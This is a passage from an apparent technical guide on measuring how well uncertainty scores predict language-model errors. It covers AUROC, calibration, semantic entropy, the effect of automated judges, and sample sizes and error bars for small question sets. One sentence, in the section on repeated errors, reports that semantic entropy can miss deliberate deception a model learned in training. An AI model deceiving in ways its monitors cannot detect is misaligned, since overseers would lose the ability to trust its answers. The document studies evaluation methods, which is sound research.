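A similar effect appears in comparisons between real models. On the results page, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has 79% right answers and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 57%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Fable 5.2 has the higher rate despite giving fewer wrong answers because its rate covers only the 21% of questions it didn't get right.

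A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. A model that declined every question would have a rate and a net score of zero, and that net score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure answer diversity. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 1.1 of the benchmark has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each one once. A wrong answer could therefore be one the model always gives or one it would change on the next attempt. Jackson and colleagues ran the original benchmark ten times for some models and found that the net score barely changed, but new errors on some questions could have cancelled out corrections on others.

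## Testing whether uncertainty scores predict mistakes

An uncertainty score can serve as a warning only if wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. To test this, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, compute the score for each reply, and have a judge (a person, a rule or another model) mark the replies right or wrong. The result also depends on the judge, and a poor one can make the worst scoring method look like the best.

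### Ranking and calibration

Suppose that a model gives six answers, and two confidence scores each estimate the probability that an answer is right:

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 4 | No | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 5 | No | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 6 | No | 0.91 | 0.33 |

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties count half. There are nine such pairs here. Score A orders all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Score B orders four correctly, ties on four and reverses one, so its AUROC is (4 + 2)/9 ≈ 0.67.

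AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above each threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that the scores order correctly. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC works equally well for probabilities, log-probabilities and entropies.

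*Selective answering* means withholding the least certain answers. With Score A, accuracy is 50% if the model gives all six answers, 60% if it withholds one, 75% if it withholds two and 100% if it withholds three. Farquhar and colleagues summarise such figures as the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), which is roughly the average accuracy over all cut-offs. For Score A it is 0.81, even though the ranking is perfect. A model with five right answers out of six and a perfect ranking would get 0.97, so AURAC partly measures how often the model is right.

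Neither measure shows that Score A is badly calibrated. Its average confidence is 0.96, but only half the answers are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

All of Score A's values fall in the top bin, so its ECE is 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46. Score B has an ECE of zero because two thirds of the answers scored 0.67 are right, as are one third of those scored 0.33.

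The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Measure | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after withholding the least certain half | 100% | 67% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.46 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.44 | 0.22 |

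Score A is better for choosing which answers a person should check, while Score B is better for telling a user how likely an answer is to be right. Score A's fault is easier to fix, because a formula fitted to labelled answers can turn its values into realistic probabilities without changing their order. No such formula can make Score B separate right answers from wrong ones. An entropy value such as 0.69 nats is not a probability, so entropy needs this kind of conversion before its calibration can be measured.

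### Semantic entropy and the scores that followed

Kuhn and colleagues introduced and first tested semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues followed in 2024 with a test on five question sets and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each set and left out any background passages, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations:

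| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with labelled examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy did about equally well for small and large models. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive with larger models. They also tested the methods on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from biographies that GPT-4 wrote. Semantic entropy again had the highest AUROC, but P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once they rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

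This was good evidence that grouping answers by meaning helped on the models of the time. Those models are several generations old, so the figure of 0.79 is weak evidence about current ones.

A year later, McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores on five newer models and four question sets. For each model and question set, they simulated 100 matches between every pair of scores. In each match, they drew an AUROC for each score from within its margin of error, and the score with the higher AUROC won. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each score a strength s such that score i beats score j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

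U, the hybrid count and Kernel Language Entropy could each plausibly have been the best score. U and the hybrid count both estimate the number of answer categories, and U does so from the network of similarities between answers. The 95% intervals for rank ran from first to third for U and Kernel Language Entropy, and from first to fourth for the hybrid count. All three scores did better overall than every version of semantic entropy.

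The counts' success is surprising because a count ignores how often each answer appears. A nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both have two categories, although their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69 nats. One stray answer in ten may therefore be a stronger sign of a mistake than its small effect on entropy suggests.

A league table shows how often a score wins, but not by how much. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters. McCabe and colleagues also left out P(True), stated confidence and agreement with the particular answer, arguing that newer methods had consistently beaten earlier ones like these. The comparison by Ilia and Aziz in the previous section suggests otherwise: each of those three came first in three of 12 combinations, and entropy never did. The league table therefore identifies the best measures of spread, which may not be the best predictors of error.

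### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated errors limit the AUROC that any measure of spread can reach. Suppose that a share c of the wrong answers are repeated errors whose scores look just like those of right answers, and that the score detects all other errors perfectly. A repeated error then has a higher uncertainty than a right answer only half the time, so

AUROC = (1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2

An AUROC of 0.79 would correspond to c = 42%. If the score detected the other errors imperfectly, c would have to be smaller, so 42% is an upper limit under these assumptions.

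Uncertainty scores predict mistakes far less well on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In February 2026, *The Confidence Manifold* reported an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with Qwen2 7B. Results for three other models ranged from 0.55 for Mistral 7B to 0.60 for GPT-2 Medium. P(True), which asks a model to check its own answer, had AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.64. On three sets of more ordinary questions, however, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B, so the weakness is specific to misconceptions.

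In the same paper, classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated right from wrong TruthfulQA answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94. This suggests the models contain information about errors that their answers don't show. But the classifiers learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question, and the answers they judged were supplied by the researchers, not written by the models. Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA alone mostly did little better than chance on other question sets. Training on several sets together helped considerably for the five models tuned to follow instructions. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

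In the blog post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that semantic entropy can also miss deliberate deception and faulty reasoning learned in training.

### Varied answers that are all right

A score can also fail by raising false alarms. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the question "What is a date?", which has several good answers. A model might give any of these sets of three:

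| Answers | Entropy (nats) | Share adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, calendar day, romantic meeting | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Planet, tool, colour | 1.10 | 0 |
| Planet, planet, fruit | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Entropy can't distinguish the first row from the second, and it makes the third look safer than the first. Ilia and Aziz conclude that the spread of a model's answers doesn't necessarily indicate whether a particular answer is right. They propose using the score in the last column instead, which they call PROBAR (probability of adequate responses). It is the share of sampled answers that a judge accepts as plausible without seeing any reference answers.

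The tests of PROBAR used four of Meta's OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and ten samples per prompt. One question set was about short passages. For example, a girl's mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?" The other tests used 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and a next-word prediction task. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in nearly every test. The main exception was OPT-13B on AmbigQA, where the two were similar. The OPT models' answers to AmbigQA varied mostly in wording, so they rarely included the different valid answers that make semantic entropy misleading.

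Mistakes in grouping answers don't explain why semantic entropy did worse than PROBAR. When Ilia and Aziz grouped the answers by hand for 50 ambiguous questions about passages, semantic entropy still did worse than the automated version of PROBAR.

The result is less convincing because PROBAR used newer Mistral models as judges, and for questions about a passage, the judge could read the passage. Some of PROBAR's advantage therefore probably came from a second, more capable model checking the answers. This would also explain why it did better even on unambiguous questions.

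The other problem is that they compared against semantic entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of categories observed. They made this adjustment because the scale of semantic entropy varied between prompts. But it gives ten answers split evenly between two categories the same maximum uncertainty score as ten answers in ten different categories. It therefore discards the number of categories, which ranked first in McCabe and colleagues' comparison.

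The argument doesn't depend on the experiment, and McCabe and colleagues accept it. Citing the paper, they write that the scores they tested "may be better understood as indicators of semantic diversity". Ilia and Aziz consider semantic entropy suitable where right answers should differ only in wording, and suggest combining it with PROBAR elsewhere. High entropy would then indicate knowledge of several good answers if the share of adequate answers is high, and ignorance if the share is low.

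### How much the judge matters

All these results depend on the answers being marked correctly. In their 2026 paper on judges, Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published from 2020 to March 2026 in the main archive of language-processing research. Of these, 61 (91%) used automated judges, and only 14 of those 61 checked the judge against human judgments. Language models were the most common judges, used in 26 papers, followed by measures of word overlap, used in 19.

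To see what this does to results, they took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous, and had people mark four models' answers. They ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC using these human labels, then repeated the ranking with many automated judges. They sorted the judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. They counted a judge as good if its F1 was above 0.7 and poor if it was below 0.3.

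The scores in this table all ranked first of seven by the human labels. The last three columns give their average rank under automated judges:

| Questions and model | Best score | Good judges | Medium judges | Poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | Agreement | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous), Llama 3.1 8B | P(True) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
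| AmbigQA (unambiguous), Llama 3.2 3B | Length-normalised log-probability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In nine of the 12 combinations of model and question type, the best uncertainty score was agreement, P(True) or stated confidence, and its average rank fell to between 4.4 and 6.4 with poor judges. In the other three, the best score was a log-probability, which stayed near the top even with poor judges.

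Poor judges could also make the worst uncertainty score look like one of the best. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, entropy over exact wordings ranked last against human labels, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under poor judges, its average rank was 1.3 and its average AUROC was about 0.96. This is probably because a strict matching rule accepts only short answers that closely resemble the reference, and short answers leave so little room for different wordings that their entropy is low whether or not they are right.

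### Random errors and biased errors

Even a judge that errs at random makes every score look less useful than it is. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a judge that flips each label with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. AUROC falls most for the best uncertainty scores, but the ranking of the scores stays the same on average.

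The formula is exact only when half the answers are right, and the judge's mistakes lower the measured AUROC more when the model is accurate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the judge mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It will mark 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones as wrong, so half of the answers it marks as wrong are actually right. A true AUROC of 0.90 would then be measured as about 0.70. For a model that rarely makes mistakes, checking every apparent error by hand is therefore worthwhile.

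Errors that depend on the score are more harmful because they can change the ranking. In the example of six answers at the start of this section, if a judge wrongly rejects answer 3, Score A still has an AUROC of 1, because the two answers that the judge accepts have the highest confidence. If the judge wrongly rejects answer 1 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.75. The judge's F1 is 0.8 in both cases. Ilia and Aziz found the same problem in real data, where even judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 differed considerably in how closely they reproduced the human ranking of scores.

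Answer length is a common cause of such errors. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the reply's six words matches, so it scores 0.29 on the usual version of ROUGE-L, which penalises extra words. Many studies require at least 0.5 and would mark this reply wrong. An answer's log-probability also tends to fall with length. Long answers then look both uncertain and wrong, so log-probability seems to detect errors when it is partly measuring length.

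Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight scores using seven ways of marking answers, four models and four question sets. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty scores when marking relied on word overlap or embedding similarity. When language models marked the answers, length ranked last. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers, and the language models' marks matched their labels best.

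How well ROUGE-L separates correct answers from wrong ones also depends on the threshold. In Ilia and Aziz's tests with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it did this well at 0.1 but only moderately well at 0.3, a threshold that would reject the reply about Paris.

Language-model judges are therefore the best default among automated methods, but they can be biased. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to judge answers and to compute the uncertainty score. If a model gives a false answer a high P(True), it may well also mark that answer correct when acting as the judge, which would make P(True) seem more accurate than it is.

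### Combining judges

Researchers can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable judge for each score and counted how often the score ranked in the top three. The share rose from 13% to 50% for the probability of the least likely token, from 13% to 33% for semantic entropy, and from 31% to 56% for answer length.

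To address this, they compute a separate AUROC from the labels of each of several judge models and prompts, then average the results. The standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04 with a single judge, and using four judges roughly halved it.

Averaging the judges' separate AUROCs makes the result steadier, but the average is still too low because random errors lower each AUROC. A majority vote on each label would reduce these errors if the judges erred independently. Three judges that each err 10% of the time would produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. Neither method corrects a mistake that all the judges share, such as accepting a popular misconception. Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks on which a program can check the answer exactly, such as mathematics and code, although these don't test factual recall.

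### A procedure for checking the result

For twenty questions, a person can mark every answer, which avoids most of these problems. A larger study can use an automated judge and check it as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of answers and label them by hand, without looking at the scores or the judge's verdicts. Ilia and Aziz found that 100 labelled answers per model and question type were enough to tell good judges from poor ones. Have a second person label some of them, to show how often people disagree.
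2. Compute the AUROC of every score on this sample twice, once with the human labels and once with the judge's. Compare the two rankings as well as the values. If the best score changes, the judge isn't suitable for this comparison, even if it agrees with people on most answers. A judge that worked in an earlier study needs the same check, because its errors may fall differently on new questions, models or scores.
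3. Include simple baselines, such as the length of the answer and the apparent difficulty of the question. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that semantic entropy predicted errors in synthetic arithmetic no better than a count of digits and operations did. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it had an AUROC of 0.87 and clearly beat a measure of difficulty.
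4. Read the confident errors, meaning the answers with low uncertainty that the judge marked wrong. Some will be mistakes by the judge, faults in the question or different answers that the software grouped together. Farquhar and colleagues found that their software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis. The cases that remain are probably errors that the model repeats. Keep any answers selected this way out of the random sample, since including them would distort the AUROC.
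5. Read the uncertain answers that the judge marked right. They may come from questions with several valid answers or from grouping that is too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The software counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

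## Deciding how many questions are enough

An average over twenty questions would change if the researcher picked twenty other questions, and would change a little if the model answered the same twenty again. Repeating the same questions more times reduces only the second kind of change. The number of questions a study needs depends on the claim being tested. One question can show that a model makes a certain mistake, but showing that one uncertainty score is better than another can take well over a thousand questions.

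### Questions and repeats

Miller's formula for the variance of an average score also works for entropy. Suppose that a study estimates the entropy of a model's answers to each of Q questions, using K answers per question, and averages the results. Write B for the variance between questions and W/K for the variance that chance adds to each estimate. The chance deviations average zero on every question, so the two variances add up, and averaging over Q independent questions divides both by Q:

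variance of the average = B/Q + W/(QK)

The second term is exact for accuracy and approximate for entropy. As an example, let B be 0.64, so that a typical question lies 0.8 nats from the average, and let W be 1.6, so that ten answers leave a variance of 0.16 per question. The *standard error*, the square root of the variance of the average, is the typical size of its chance error:

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error (nats) |
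|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.18 |
| 20 | Unlimited | – | 0.18 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.06 |

With 2,000 answers, the standard error is 0.18 nats if they are spread over 20 questions and 0.06 nats if they are spread over 200. If the claim is only about those 20 questions, the between-question variance B no longer adds to the error, and ten answers per question give a standard error of 0.09 nats.

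According to the formula, adding questions is better than adding answers, but a new question usually costs more because someone has to write it and check its reference answer. If a question costs as much as c answers, the best number of answers per question is √(cW/B). In the example, this number is ten if a question costs as much as 40 answers. When measuring entropy, K can't be very small whatever the costs, because the entropy of a single answer is always zero.

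To calculate the standard error, a researcher can divide the variance of the Q estimates by Q and take the square root. That variance already includes both B and W, so the researcher doesn't need to know them. In Miller's accuracy example with evenly spread difficulty, 20 questions with ten answers each have a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Treating them as 200 independent answers would wrongly give 3.5.

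### More questions do not remove a bias

The formula covers only chance error, so adding questions does not correct the plug-in bias or a biased choice of questions. Suppose the plug-in bias is 0.3 nats and the study reports a 95% interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval contains the true value 68% of the time with 20 questions but only about 0.3% of the time with 200, because the added questions narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

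A comparison between models can still be valid if the bias affects both equally, but the bias is usually larger for the model with more varied answers. With a larger budget, it is therefore worth sampling many more answers to a few questions, perhaps 100 each, to see how much the estimates rise.

### Error bars on small sets

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works on small question sets. They simulated models with true accuracies anywhere from 0 to 100%, generated results for 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. This frequency, called the *interval coverage*, should be 95% for a 95% interval.

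With 100 questions, the normal interval's coverage averaged only 92.5% across all accuracies, and it was lower on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results many times, also had too little coverage. The normal interval's coverage is lowest when accuracy is near 0 or 100%. For a model that is right 98% of the time, a normal interval from 100 questions has a coverage of about 87%, mainly because the model gets all 100 right 13% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point.

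Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for right-or-wrong results. The *Wilson interval* contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. The normal interval uses p̂ instead of p under the square root, which is why it shrinks to nothing when p̂ is 0 or 1. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After s successes in n questions, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it.

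Suppose that a study counts the questions on which a model gives inconsistent answers:

| Inconsistent questions | Normal interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 22 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15% |
| 2 of 22 | −3 to 21% | 3 to 28% | 3 to 28% |
| 20 of 220 | 5 to 13% | 6 to 14% | 6 to 14% |

The normal interval for 2 in 22 has a lower end of −3%, which is impossible for a rate, and its upper end is too low. With 220 questions, the choice of interval method hardly matters.

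The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, so its average coverage had to be right. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation. The Wilson interval's good coverage is more informative because that method makes no assumption about which accuracies are likely.

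Neither alternative works for average entropy, which isn't a proportion. For 20 questions, replacing 1.96 with 2.09, from Student's t distribution, accounts for the variance being an estimate. This correction doesn't help if nearly all the entropies are zero. If a model varies its answers on only 5% of questions, a set of 20 will include none of those questions 36% of the time, and both the average and its error bar will then be zero. When variation is this rare, it is better to report the number of questions with any variation, with a Wilson interval.

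That number also depends on K, because whether a question counts as "inconsistent" depends partly on how many times it is asked. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, ten answers will include a different one only about 40% of the time.

### Comparing two models

Some questions produce varied answers from most models. If two models answer the same questions, this shared effect cancels when the researcher subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question. The variance of the average difference is

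[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / Q

where A and B are the two models' results on a question. In the entropy example, each model's estimates have a variance of 0.80. With separate sets of 20 questions, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.28 nats. If both models answer the same questions and their underlying values have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.22, at no extra cost.

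Miller illustrates the use of error bars with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on two of three tests, and Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on the third. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, partly because that test has 5,000 questions, so counting how many tests each model wins would favour the wrong one.

To plan a comparison, a researcher needs its *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Miller gives the number of questions required:

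n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference, ω² is the variance across questions of the difference in the models' underlying scores, and the other two terms are the within-question variances. For the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in accuracy takes 969 questions, assuming no within-question variance and an ω² of 1/9. Miller derives this ω² from two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5. But those assumptions give an ω² of 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which lowers the number to 727 questions. An ω² of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. Either way, detecting a difference of a few percentage points takes hundreds of questions.

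For the entropy example, ω² is 0.64 and ten answers from each model add 0.16 twice, for a total of 0.96:

| True difference in average entropy (nats) | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 754 |

With 20 questions, the smallest difference the study would detect 80% of the time is 0.61 nats. This is nearly the gap between a model that always gives the same answer and one that splits evenly between two answers.

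Repeats help more when the models' answers vary a lot. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference in accuracy from about 13 points to under 8.

Miller's intervals for comparisons also rely on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models answering the same questions and found that these intervals were too narrow on small sets. They recommend a Bayesian method that estimates the correlation between the models. Another option is a permutation test, which also works for entropy and surprisal. Parikh used one to compare the surprisal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the one-word census. The test repeatedly shuffles the two models' labels within each category and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. The real difference was 0.57 bits over 96 categories,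 and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a difference that large.

### Related questions

The formulas so far treat questions as independent, but several questions may be about the same passage, person or topic. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may then get them all wrong. SimpleQA's 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded are one such cluster.

Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster. If results within clusters are unrelated, these terms roughly cancel. If they always agree, each cluster counts as one observation. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

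| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,890 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. Because MGSM translates each problem into ten languages, its 2,500 questions are about as informative as 710 unrelated ones. Similarly, rewording five questions four times each gives less information than asking twenty unrelated questions.

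Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered intervals were still too narrow on small question sets, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. The simulated data fit that model's assumptions, which gave it an advantage. For a small study, it is simpler to avoid clustered questions, or to average the scores in each cluster and treat the average as one question.

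### Showing that nothing changed

Researchers may want to show that two settings give the same results, for example that asking for answers in JSON doesn't affect their variety. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a very small study will rarely detect one even if it exists.

In Parikh's census, a test of all 5,460 pairs of models found none that shared unusual answers more often than the two models' general habits would predict. But pooling the pairs by family showed clearly that related models do share unusual answers. The test of single pairs had too little data to detect this.

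To support a claim that two results are equivalent, a researcher declares a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and tests whether the difference is smaller. The standard method runs two tests, one to rule out a difference above +2 points and the other to rule out one below −2. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied this reasoning to compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none had a declared margin.

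In one of Singh's experiments, two versions of the same model, compressed by different methods, differed in accuracy by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems. Yet 9.1% of the problems were answered correctly only by the first version, and 8.5% only by the second. The number of problems needed to compare the versions depends on this rate of disagreement rather than on the problems' difficulty. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems.

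That number is too low. It is meant to give an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero, but it gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing, and both must pass. Because the tests never fail on the same data, their 20% chances of failure add up, leaving a 60% chance of success. Reaching 80% would take about 3,780 problems. In the entropy example, showing that two settings agree within 0.2 nats would take about 206 questions.

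Two models can also have the same average accuracy but differ on individual questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, and in 145 of them the accuracy was identical. In 128 of those 145, the two models still got different questions right. Average entropy can also stay the same if answers become more varied on some questions and less varied on others. The number of questions that changed is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

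The error bars above also leave out variation from the scoring rule. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts one model's final answer from its text, the measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%.

### Why AUROC needs more data than accuracy

Every question contributes equally to accuracy. AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, so its precision depends mostly on whichever group is smaller. For an AUROC of A, with w wrong answers and r right ones, a standard approximation for its variance is

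[A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (wr)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than a random right one, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than two random right ones. For an AUROC of 0.75, this gives:

| Questions | Wrong answers | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of AUROC |
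|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With 100 questions and 15 errors, the 95% interval for AUROC runs from about 0.60 to 0.90, so the uncertainty score could be anywhere from barely useful to very good. Adding 900 questions that the model gets right would hardly narrow the interval. As models improve, a test of uncertainty scores needs more questions to collect the same number of errors. Harder questions would produce more errors, but choosing questions because a model fails them can change the AUROC itself.

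Comparing two scores is even harder. Suppose one has an AUROC of 0.75 and the other 0.80 on the same answers, 15% of the answers are wrong, and the chance errors of the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take roughly 1,800 questions, far more than Ilia and Aziz used to rank their scores.

The approximation assumes a particular shape for the distributions of scores, so it is more useful for planning than for reporting. To report an interval, researchers often use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals were too narrow for F1, which, like AUROC, isn't a simple average. They didn't test AUROC, but with only a few errors it would be safer to assume that its intervals are also too narrow.

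### Calibration on small sets

Expected calibration error (ECE) comes out too high on small question sets because it adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy while ignoring their direction, so chance errors can't cancel.

Take a perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers, ten each at confidences of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. In the 75% bin, seven or eight of the ten answers should be right, but six or fewer will be right 22% of the time. The other bins also miss their targets by chance. The expected ECE is:

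| Answers per bin | Total answers | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

An ECE of 0.10 from 100 answers is therefore not evidence of poor calibration. Using two bins of fifty answers would lower the average ECE to about 0.05, but overconfidence on some answers could then cancel out underconfidence on others in the same bin.

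A simple check is to keep the stated confidences and simulate the outcomes. A program marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, then calculates the ECE over all the answers. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would produce. Only an observed ECE above that range suggests miscalibration.

### How well small sets rank models

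Ranking very different models is easier than measuring any of them precisely. In Parikh's census, ranking the 105 models by surprisal on the original 31 prompts gives nearly the same order as ranking them on all 96. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.92, where 1 would mean they were identical.

The 31 prompts are also part of the 96, which raises the correlation. Parikh therefore randomly split the 96 categories in half 50 times and compared the rankings from the two halves. The median correlation was 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how test length affects reliability, the correlation would be 0.93 between two full sets of 96, about 0.81 between two separate sets of 31 prompts, and about 0.74 between two sets of 20.

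These correlations are high partly because the models differ so much, from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Opus 4.5 stayed at or near the bottom whichever other models Parikh compared it with, but many models in the middle have overlapping error bars. Parikh advises against drawing conclusions from the order of neighbouring models.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied the same problem for accuracy in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* A micro-benchmark is a small selection of questions from a large test. Using results from several hundred models, they asked how far apart two models' accuracies must be on the full test for the micro-benchmark to rank the models correctly at least 80% of the time.

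With ten random questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, models had to be about 20 points apart to be ranked. Methods that use other models' results to choose informative questions could rank models with smaller gaps, but even the best needed at least 3 points on MMLU and 6.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With about 250 or more questions, random selection was competitive with these methods, and both could rank models about 2 points apart.

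Similar models are harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each on questions from the harder MMLU-Pro. About half of the pairs were too close to rank reliably with 25 questions, and about a fifth still were with 1,000.

These requirements look much lower than Miller's because ranking two models correctly is a lower standard than finding a statistically significant difference between them. Ranking them correctly 80% of the time requires a true difference of 0.84 standard errors, while detecting the difference with statistical significance 80% of the time requires 2.8. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so significance takes about eleven times as many questions. A small set of questions can therefore be useful for choosing which models to study further, but its results are weak evidence that one model is better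 than another.

Adding questions may also help little if the questions are bad. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for tests that help developers choose between ways of training a model. They define signal as the spread of scores between different models, and noise as how much a model's score moves between the last few saved versions in a training run. Their results therefore don't measure the sampling error in the formulas above.

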